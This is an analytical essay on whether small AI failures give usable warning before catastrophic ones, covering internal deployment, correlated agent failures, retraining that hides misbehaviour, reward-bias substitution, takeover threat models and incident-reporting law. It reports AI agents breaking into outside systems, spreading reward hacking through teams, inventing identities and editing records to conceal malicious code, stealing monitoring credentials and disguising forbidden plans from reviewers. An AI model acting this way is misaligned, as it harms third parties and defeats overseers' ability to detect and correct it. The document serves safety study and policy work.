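Gradual progress inside a company can look like a jump from outside. A developer that uses a model only internally may watch it fail in small ways for months while customers, researchers and governments see nothing. These outsiders would first encounter the model, or a successor, when it was already highly capable. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the internal research model was not intended for general release. Outsiders know of its break-in only because Anthropic searched its records and published what it found.

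Public use also supplies evidence that tests cannot. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said its confidence rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without major incidents. A model used only inside the company has no such record. The record for Opus 4.6 was itself less complete than it seemed, since an early version had broken into an outside system during testing in January, and nobody discovered this until August.

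Internal deployment lets a developer monitor its own staff's use closely and withdraw access at once, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. The developer can therefore still get warning shots from a model it keeps internal, but only the developer can act on them.

### Many systems failing at once

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in a debate with Shah that if the world were full of AI systems, they might give no warning of deception because they would be so alike. He expected most of them to be copies or adaptations of the same general system, so either nearly all would be aligned or nearly all would be misaligned. A lone deceptive AI might reveal itself by striking too early because it feared that a rival would strike first or that its developer would replace it with a system that had different goals. But if the other systems shared its goals, it would have no reason to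 hurry. They could all wait and then turn on people together, leaving no time to recover.

Shah replied that this assumes a discontinuity in which the whole population of AIs goes from barely able to deceive anyone to able to carry out a coordinated takeover, with nothing in between. The usual arguments for expecting gradual progress apply to a population as much as to a single system. Shah also doubted that misaligned systems would have the same wrong goal, since companies adapt their models to different jobs with different data, and pointed out that humans fail to coordinate even though they are very similar to one another.

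Hubinger denied relying on a discontinuity, and another participant offered a version of the argument that clearly avoids one. Suppose AIs gradually get better at taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. If they master deception and judgment before they are able to take over, the first attempt will succeed, because no AI will try before it is ready. Shah asked why such systems would not deceive people about smaller things in the meantime, such as by tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money.

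The reply was that people would punish the AI or shut it down, so it would hold back. That requires every system to be patient, because a single system with a short-term goal would reveal the secret. Shah's position therefore seems stronger for the near future, when many systems have short-term goals and judge their chances badly. It weakens if developers train away the impatient systems.

Systems can also fail together without deception. A shared fault can affect every copy of a model on the same day, and agents can learn bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied such learning in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or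 report the fault.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of their work, and 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

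Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. Vaid planted one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On the first problem, cheating among the others rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the figure after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

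These results make a jump in the number of agents more worrying in one respect. A developer that tested agents one at a time would have measured a failure rate of 7%, and the same agents in a team could have reached 94% with no change in the model. But cheating spread through the networks over several rounds, so a monitor could have caught it early. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, which is evidence that advanced systems won't all fail alike. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

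The experiments covered only programming tasks with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The experiments are good evidence that one failure can set off many, but they don't show how often the first failure occurs in ordinary work.

### How far AI advances during an investigation

Even if small failures occur, the next system may already be in use before people understand them. If the length of task that AI can complete (its time horizon) doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during an investigation of t months. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month investigation spans about 1.67 doublings, so the tasks AI can complete become 2^1.67 ≈ 3.2 times as long. The table compares this with the older doubling time of seven months.

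| Delay | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks (the initial term of METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents) | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| About 7 months (from Anthropic's January incident to its discovery) | 3.8 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

The same formula gives the time systems would spend in Kokotajlo's range. If systems at the upper end can do tasks 100 times as long as systems at the lower end, AI would cross the range in about two years. If the tasks are only four times as long, it would take about seven months, hardly longer than a thorough investigation. Nobody knows how wide the range is, and a system that can do tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as dangerous.

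Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 illustrates the problem. By the time the company published it, about six weeks after first disclosing the incident, Anthropic already had newer models and could show that they behaved better than Mythos 5. But it still had not found a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

People can often act before they fully understand a failure. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began its review. AI can also speed up the investigation itself. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, which human readers could not have done in weeks. Most importantly, a developer can hold access steady while capability grows. The calculation is a reason to grant new permissions only as fast as people can investigate failures, even if models improve faster.

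### First critical tries

All these jumps matter most if they carry AI past the point where people can recover. Joe Carlsmith examines this in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. People often say that humanity must get alignment right on the first critical try because it will not be able to learn from failure. Carlsmith defines that try as the first time AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. There are four versions:

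- **Unilateral:** a single AI could take over without help from other AIs.
- **Coordinated:** a group of AIs could take over by working together, and would be able to organize themselves to do so.
- **Correlated over a short period:** humans would lose control if enough AIs sought power at around the same time, even without coordinating.
- **Correlated over a long period:** the same would happen even if the AIs' attempts were spread over a longer time.

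Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent the unilateral kind altogether by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. Coordination is harder to prevent, because the defense against one powerful AI may consist largely of other powerful AIs. If those AIs joined it, little would be left to oppose them. Cutting off unmonitored channels between AIs would help, though OpenAI's agents made their own channel by turning a software store into a message board.

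Correlated failures are harder to handle when they happen close together. If a second AI escapes human control six months after the first, people may have dealt with the first by then, but they may not have if the gap is only a few days. Carlsmith notes that a war or natural disaster could prompt many systems to seek power at once, and that one system's visible attempt could encourage others. Agents in Vaid's networks showed a mild form of this second effect when they changed their behavior after seeing what a neighbor had done.

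These definitions concern what AI systems could do, so none of them requires deception. Deception affects how much people can learn beforehand about what the systems would choose to do. Carlsmith points out that people can still learn from any failure short of the final one, including a takeover attempt that they catch. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first try, such as landing on the moon, because they have practiced in safer conditions that were similar enough. The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI that cannot take over resembles one that can closely enough for its failures to be informative.

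Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book is the basis for If Anyone Builds It, doubt that a weaker AI's failures will be alarming enough to serve as a warning. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. AI may therefore show no unmistakably frightening behavior while it is still weak enough to be safe. The argument does not depend on the AI deceiving anyone, since the harm could stay small just because the AI could not yet do more. They add that a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it at the last second, so any disaster that served as a warning would have to come from a much weaker system.

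Their point about scale is convincing, and it is a serious problem for anyone who expects a warning shot to kill many people. It matters less if a warning shot only has to reveal the danger. Mythos 5's package was online for less than an hour and reached 15 machines, but the transcript shows the model recognizing that an action might be a real attack and finding a reason to continue. Although the harm was small, investigators could see what a more capable system with the same disposition might do.

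## What correcting a small failure does to later ones

A small failure helps prevent a later one only if the response removes its cause. When OpenAI rebuilt its software store, Artifactory, it closed one route to the internet but did nothing about whatever made its agents look for one. Developers can also retrain the model, but they may misjudge the effect.

### Three outcomes of retraining

Suppose the software company catches its repair agent deleting a test. The company puts the agent through hundreds of similar situations and penalizes every deletion, and from then on the agent passes all the company's checks. At least three things may have happened.

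| Outcome | What the agent has learned | What it does later |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is corrected | Fix the fault | Repairs code in every kind of project |
| The behavior stops only in familiar situations | Leave tests alone in projects like those used for retraining | Deletes a test in a programming language it rarely sees |
| Only the visible failures stop | Clear the warning in ways that reviewers don't penalize | Writes code that passes the test without doing the job |

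The company sees the same clean record whether the correction stopped all the failures or only the visible ones. In the second case it is worse off in one respect, because fake repairs are harder to notice than missing files.

This resembles the prediction, in a reply to Kokotajlo's *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020), that only patient, treacherous systems would remain. But retraining can make the remaining failures harder to see even when no system is hiding anything. Suppose an agent has 100 bad habits, 90 of them easy to see, and each round of retraining removes 90% of the easy-to-see habits and 10% of the others. After two rounds, about one easy-to-see habit and eight hard-to-see ones remain. The agent is safer because it has 91% fewer bad habits. But nine in ten of those left are hard to see, compared with one in ten at the start, so its next failure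 is less likely to give a warning.

The strength of this selection depends on how developers use their tests. Carlsmith distinguishes between using a misbehavior detector to train a model and using it only to check the result. Both can favor models that get past the detector, because a developer who keeps changing the training until the check comes out clean is also selecting for models that pass. But he expects training with the detector to do this much more readily.

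Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* assumes, for the sake of discussion, that companies work hard to make models safe in day-to-day situations but take only basic precautions against a takeover. Such companies would have a long list of corrected failures, all of them everyday ones.

### Misbehavior that returns when the prompt changes

Experiments provide good evidence that retraining can stop a behavior in some situations but leave it in others. Much of this evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning its users may go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies in *Conditional misalignment*.

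One remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, and asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, it gave a bad answer less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the training data. With the same instruction, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave bad answers 22% of the time.

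The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes that contained poison if and only if they contained fish. After training on a set in which a fifth of the recipes contained poison, GPT-4o gave bad answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

Another remedy, retraining the model after the bad training, is closest to what a developer does after a warning shot. The team trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After the full 10,000, bad answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. With the Python instruction, they occurred about 0.4% of the time, roughly ten times as often as without it, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These remaining bad answers were rare and came from only two of the eight questions,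 so the retraining seems to have removed most of the problem and hidden a little of it.

The last remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior look acceptable or expected. The model is then less likely to learn that it is a bad assistant in general. The researchers used a dataset in which 90 answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those 90. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and most of the new models almost never did so. But when the test included the same instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. With a differently worded inoculation, a much narrower range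 of prompts did this, so the size of the effect depends on details that a developer might not think to vary.

These experiments were small and artificial, and they did not use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use for agents. But Dubiński and colleagues also describe a 2025 Anthropic study that did use it, in a realistic setting. The models had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude.

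Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons why inoculation worked better for Anthropic than for them. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned in writing, and cheating on a test is a milder fault than adopting a Nazi persona. The experiments partly support these explanations. After GPT-4.1 learned from its own examples to give false answers to trivia questions, the inoculation instruction triggered misalignment in 11.6% of its answers to the open-ended questions, compared with 21.6% after it learned from another model's examples.

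This can happen without deception, because the model has learned to behave differently in different contexts and its developer has tested only some of them. Widening access safely is therefore harder, since a new permission also changes the context. Developers who know which training data caused a failure can put similar cues into their tests, but others have to guess which cues to include.

### Correcting one fault and causing another

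Retraining can also replace a fault that developers measure with one that they don't. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with long-windedness, a common fault in chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. Such programs tend to favor long answers, and an obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty:

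adjusted score = original score − λ × (length in tokens ÷ 100)

The researchers trained a small version of Meta's open model Llama with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, four times at each setting. They then measured each model's answer length, stated confidence and accuracy.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
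| Share of open-ended factual questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the model's responses, as intended. But the model also became more confident and less accurate, and its stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Expressions of doubt take up words, so a penalty on length discourages them. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, though, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the penalty had worked. Without the penalty, the same training did not reduce accuracy, which is strong evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

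Lamparth and colleagues also proved that some kinds of test can never reveal such a substitution. Many developers check a corrected reward model by having it score a fixed collection of answers. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that may be rare or absent in that collection. In the standard mathematical model of this training, the chance of an answer changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

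Here β is a setting that controls how closely the trained model stays to the original.

The effect of training with a corrected reward model depends on the starting model. Suppose a chatbot can give either a confident guess or a careful answer, the corrected reward model scores the guess 2 points higher, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of a guess by e² ≈ 7.4. A chatbot that guessed 1% of the time will guess 7% of the time after training, while one that guessed half the time will guess 88% of the time. The reward model is the same in both cases, and so are its scores on any fixed collection of answers.

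The theorem generalizes this. The researchers constructed four cases in which every possible measurement on the fixed collection gives the same result, even for a tester who knows the true quality of every answer. Training succeeds in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth, making the answers worse. To tell the cases apart, developers have to examine what the model produces after training and measure traits they were not trying to change.

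Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to establish a clean success. Twelve found that the quality of the trained model's own answers had improved, but did not report what had happened to a stated list of other traits. Checking even a good list would not rule out changes in traits that were not on it.

### Ten failures that retraining reduced

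The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers used AI agents to look for training methods that would reduce ten failures in small open models. These failures included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. Five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and shared their results.

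The researchers guarded against several of the false successes described above. Each failure had three to five benchmarks from different sources, and they scored a method on each by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 0. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they kept one safety benchmark hidden from the agents.

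For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvement also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the failure. This is evidence that retraining can change behavior in situations it did not include. Variety mattered, because the improvement did not generalize when the agents optimized a single benchmark. A company that retrained its repair agent only on deleted tests would be training too narrowly in the same way.

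The agents also did better than people under the study's conditions. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods.

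In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test covering all ten failures. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that correcting one failure can worsen another, which is why Sonnet 5 had to address all ten together. A failure may lack a benchmark because it is new or because it seemed too minor in weaker models, and without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve. A handful of recorded cases from small warning shots might be enough to build a test.

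The agents sometimes cheated. The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. Most of the 39 resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals. The study reported none of the flagged methods among its results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could go wrong even if no AI sabotages it. Much of this research involves vague tasks that are hard to check, so the results could look convincing but contain serious errors, and developers would trust a system they had failed to align. The ten failures are among the easier cases because benchmarks exist for them.

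### Generalization without room for mistakes

Developers can never test directly for some failures, because failing the test would be the disaster. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Suppose a developer relies on an AI's motives to stop it from seizing control when it has a real opportunity. The developer can train and test the AI only in safe situations, where it has no such opportunity, so its good behavior has to carry over to dangerous ones. If it doesn't, nobody can retrain the AI and try again.

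Carlsmith points out that people often manage this kind of inference. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. The inference is harder to make about an AI because people may be unable to judge its behavior even in safe situations, may be unable to create the situations they want to study, and do not understand how it works inside. The AI may also be trying to mislead them.

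Carlsmith considers the last of these difficulties the most serious, but it doesn't arise with a system that conceals nothing. He asks why an AI that reliably follows instructions in safe situations, and is not faking, would suddenly stop. He suggests that power might corrupt it, that new options might expose a weakness in its training, or that further reflection might lead it to strange conclusions. Write access exposed such a weakness in the repair agent.

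Some flaws are also survivable. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, not one whose values they would trust to run the world, and that an AI can do this reliably even with odd or imperfect motives. Carlsmith also objects to counting every strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard while ignoring the many cases in which AI behaves well in unfamiliar situations. The objection is fair, but the good cases are evidence of how an AI will handle dangerous options only to the extent that those options resemble ones it has already met.

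This is also the main point of disagreement over "first critical tries". In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) accepts Yudkowsky's claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He says Yudkowsky often conflates the two.

### Whether gradual access narrows the gap

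Carlsmith gives an example of a change in circumstances that should be easy to handle. An AI can press a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task. Its developers train it not to press the button, but it has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, and they want to know whether it will press the button when it does. They can practice by training the AI without any fans of the Jets, the Patriots or the Bills, then checking how it behaves with each group. If it never presses the button, they have little reason to expect it to do so with Dolphins fans.

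Gradual access makes this kind of practice possible. A company can train its repair agent on three projects and check whether it leaves the tests unchanged in a fourth. Then it can give the agent write access to one more folder, or a $10 budget, and see whether the good behavior carries over. Each step helps prepare the agent for later ones, and a failure along the way does little damage.

Carlsmith advises developers not to increase an AI's abilities and its options at the same time. He argues that it is easier to predict what a kind person will do with a new opportunity to steal than what the same person will do after taking a drug that greatly increases intelligence. He therefore recommends improving a system while its access is restricted, testing it again, and only then giving it new options. He admits that developers may not always be able to separate gains in ability from new options.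 A more capable system can also do harm in more situations, which leaves fewer that are safe for testing.

A record of successful steps is only modest evidence that the next step will succeed. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next step will fail as 1/(n + 2) after n steps without a failure, which is still 1 in 20 after 18 steps. The rule assumes that the steps are alike and that the developers know nothing else about the system. Developers usually know more, and they can run the system thousands of times at each step. But those runs test only the access the system already has, and the step that gives it dangerous options may be unlike all the others. Retraining after a failure also makes the earlier record less useful, because that record describes the system before the change.

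Developers could try to rehearse the dangerous step by making an AI believe that it has a chance to seize power when it does not. Carlsmith doubts that they can rely on this, because a very capable AI may recognize the deception. Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, and an AI that has met many fake opportunities to seize power may likewise treat a real one as fake.

Gradual access therefore narrows the gap most for a system that hides nothing, gains one kind of option at a time and does not become more capable along the way. It cannot close the gap, because the developers eventually have to grant an option whose misuse would be unacceptable. Carlsmith adds that each later leap to new dangerous options is a separate try. He also notes that success with one leap is some evidence that the method works, and that a safe and capable AI could help prepare for the next.

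### Apollo 1 and the alchemists

How far engineers can trust a correction depends partly on whether they know what went wrong. On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers do not, because nobody can analyze in detail what goes wrong inside an AI. They compare AI developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad but did not know what to stop using, because they did not know that mercury was the poison. By contrast, they argue, NASA could learn from the Apollo 1 fire because it was already close to having a working spacecraft and its engineers understood every component. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded.

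Developers have traced more of the causes than this comparison suggests. OpenAI linked its agents' behavior to unsolvable tasks and to rewards for persistence, and Anthropic linked Mythos 5's recklessness to a training decision. Dubiński and colleagues cite researchers who identified features inside a model that control emergent misalignment, and others who traced unwanted behavior in leading models to uneven formatting in their training data.

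AI researchers can also test what caused a failure by training the model again without the suspected cause, an experiment that accident investigators usually can't run. Lamparth and colleagues trained the same model with and without the length penalty, so they could identify the penalty as the cause. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and it gave bad answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost none.

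The NASA engineers identified only a probable cause of the fire, but they also found conditions that made it worse, such as flammable materials in the cabin and vent controls that were behind the flames. Engineers can make a spacecraft safer by removing such conditions even if they are never certain what produced the spark. AI developers can likewise remove impossible tasks and shared logins without fully understanding why a model misuses them.

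Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case about what happens inside the model. Most of the causes developers have found are in the training data, the rewards and the test environment. These causes explain why a failure became more likely, but not what the model has learned instead or what it will do with options it has never had. Engineers who understand every component can check whether a repair creates a new hazard. Lamparth and colleagues found their new hazard only because they had thought to measure confidence.

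## How warnings go unnoticed, unreported or misread

Developers can correct a failure only if they know it happened, and outsiders can learn from it only if someone tells them. Even then, people may draw the wrong lesson. In 2026, some warnings went unnoticed, some went unreported and some were misread.

### Break-ins that sat in the logs

Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organization's machine in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover the break-in for about seven months, even though it had a transcript of the whole episode. Anthropic began searching its old cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic used AI agents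 to finish the search quickly, and they missed a group of transcripts that included the January break-in. Staff found that group in August while collecting material for a planned outside review by METR. Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

People cannot read this many transcripts themselves. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read all 481 million, and 77 years to read just the 9.2 million that the first stage of the search flagged. AI has to do most of the reading, and people depend on its judgment of which transcripts deserve their attention.

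Many alarms come from a side effect of the misbehavior, as in a hacking test for which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the institute's account of the worst run. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, researched its maintainers, and invented several identities to persuade one of them to approve the change. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. But the institute's first security alert came from the agent's use of the anonymity network Tor to get around restrictions on the code-hosting site GitHub.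 OpenAI's agents were likewise discovered in early July because they overloaded Artifactory. In either case, an agent that caused less disruption might have continued for longer.

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. AI companies moved quickly to lock their systems down after the summer's break-ins, but Verma points out that people cannot contain or control what they cannot detect.

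Warnings can go unnoticed if the tools that monitor AI systems are vulnerable to attack. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. That month, METR also argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. OpenAI's agents had already stolen credentials belonging to the company's monitoring tool on July 19.

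But detection lags behind capability partly because developers don't use some of the tools they have. For example, it would have helped OpenAI to run its existing monitors on the July tests.

### Reporting rules and near misses

A developer that notices a failure may not tell anyone. According to Techdirt, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. On May 26, they began to pose as one of its administrators, creating an account with the same name except for a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e". The public heard about this only in September, although OpenAI seems to have known for months.

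California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI oversight, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu noted in calling for federal rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

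| Incident | Does it count if nobody was hurt? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them | No |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | No, unless there is other harm, such as damage to property |
| The developer loses control of a model | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Yes, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it |

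The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, so most near misses fall outside the duty to report. Anthropic's four break-ins are probably exempt, since there is no sign that anyone was hurt and the company found no attempt to conceal evidence. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case because the agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer in a test of hacking skill rather than of deception. Lawyers could argue about whether that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

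New York's RAISE Act, largely modeled on the California law, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Shorter deadlines help regulators warn other companies, but the 72 hours begin only when the developer learns of the incident, so the rule would not have required a report of Opus 4.6's break-in before August.

California's duty to report incidents applies whether or not a model has been released, so in principle it covers internal deployment. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models, but these summaries don't list what has gone wrong. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's annual summaries will be anonymous, so outside researchers will learn little from any single case.

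Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that the most serious near-term risks may arise inside AI companies, where agents have broad permissions over the research and infrastructure that will produce the next generation of models. No federal framework requires an independent assessment of these risks.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites aviation, healthcare and industrial operations as fields where formal systems record near misses as well as accidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already has definitions that would allow the same for AI. It calls an event that leads to harm an "AI incident" and one that could plausibly lead to an incident an "AI hazard". A law that required reports of serious hazards would cover the break-ins of 2026 whether or not anyone was hurt.

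### What investigators need to see

A report that an agent deleted a test does not explain why it did so. Ezell and colleagues group the possible causes into three types, illustrated here with the repair agent. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as training that rewarded it for clearing warnings. Contextual factors come from the setting, such as write access to the test files. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent used its information, such as misreading the engineer's request. All three can contribute to the same deletion, and each suggests a different remedy.

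To tell these causes apart, investigators need the agent's activity logs, including its written reasoning, and records of what changed between versions of the system. They also need to know which tools the agent could use, with what permissions, and how those tools responded. In serious cases, they may need to rerun the same version of the model under the same conditions. Even a complete log may not show the cause, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its actions.

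A warning can be hard to interpret without a log of the AI system's reasoning. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make it reveal private data. The public advisories describe the attack but not the assistant's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the assistant had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had failed to refuse commands it recognized as malicious, which would be a very different warning.

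The records may also disappear. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage altogether. Anthropic could reconstruct the January break-in seven months later because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. If a similar failure had happened at a customer's company and nobody had noticed for seven months, the evidence might have been gone. Longer storage would fix this but reduce privacy, so Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where agents do riskier work, such as handling money.

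Public databases cannot fill the gap, because they rely mostly on news reports. One database entry, OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), summarizes the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic in a few AI-generated sentences. Entries like this are useful for spotting broad trends but have too little detail for finding causes. Ezell and colleagues cite an example in which two accidents involved the same self-driving vehicle and did similar harm, but one began with unexpected braking and the other with a misidentified stop sign. In a database with too little context, both could be recorded as the same kind of collision.

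The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A draft of the accompanying code of practice also asked them to describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis.

### METR's proposal and what has come of it

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published its own proposal for what a thorough investigation should cover. As The Decoder describes it, investigators should establish which models misbehaved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators should then look for the cause in training and ask whether the developer's planned remedy would address it.

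To investigate a model's misbehavior, outside researchers would need to run the model themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Ideally, developers would also retrain the model without part of its data to see whether the misbehavior goes away. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

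The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack fell well short of this, since the investigators could not run the main model and were not asked how the behavior arose in training. METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks. Its list of updates, which runs to November 5, includes no findings from that work, but the list omits some of METR's reports.

METR has published other work on Anthropic, on varying terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in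 October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

An inquiry into the causes of misbehavior will run into the same conflict, even though that assessment was not about misbehavior. Investigators can't explain how training made a model reckless without describing the training, which is what a company least wants its competitors to read. METR states when redactions affected its findings, which tells readers that something is missing but doesn't let them check the conclusion.

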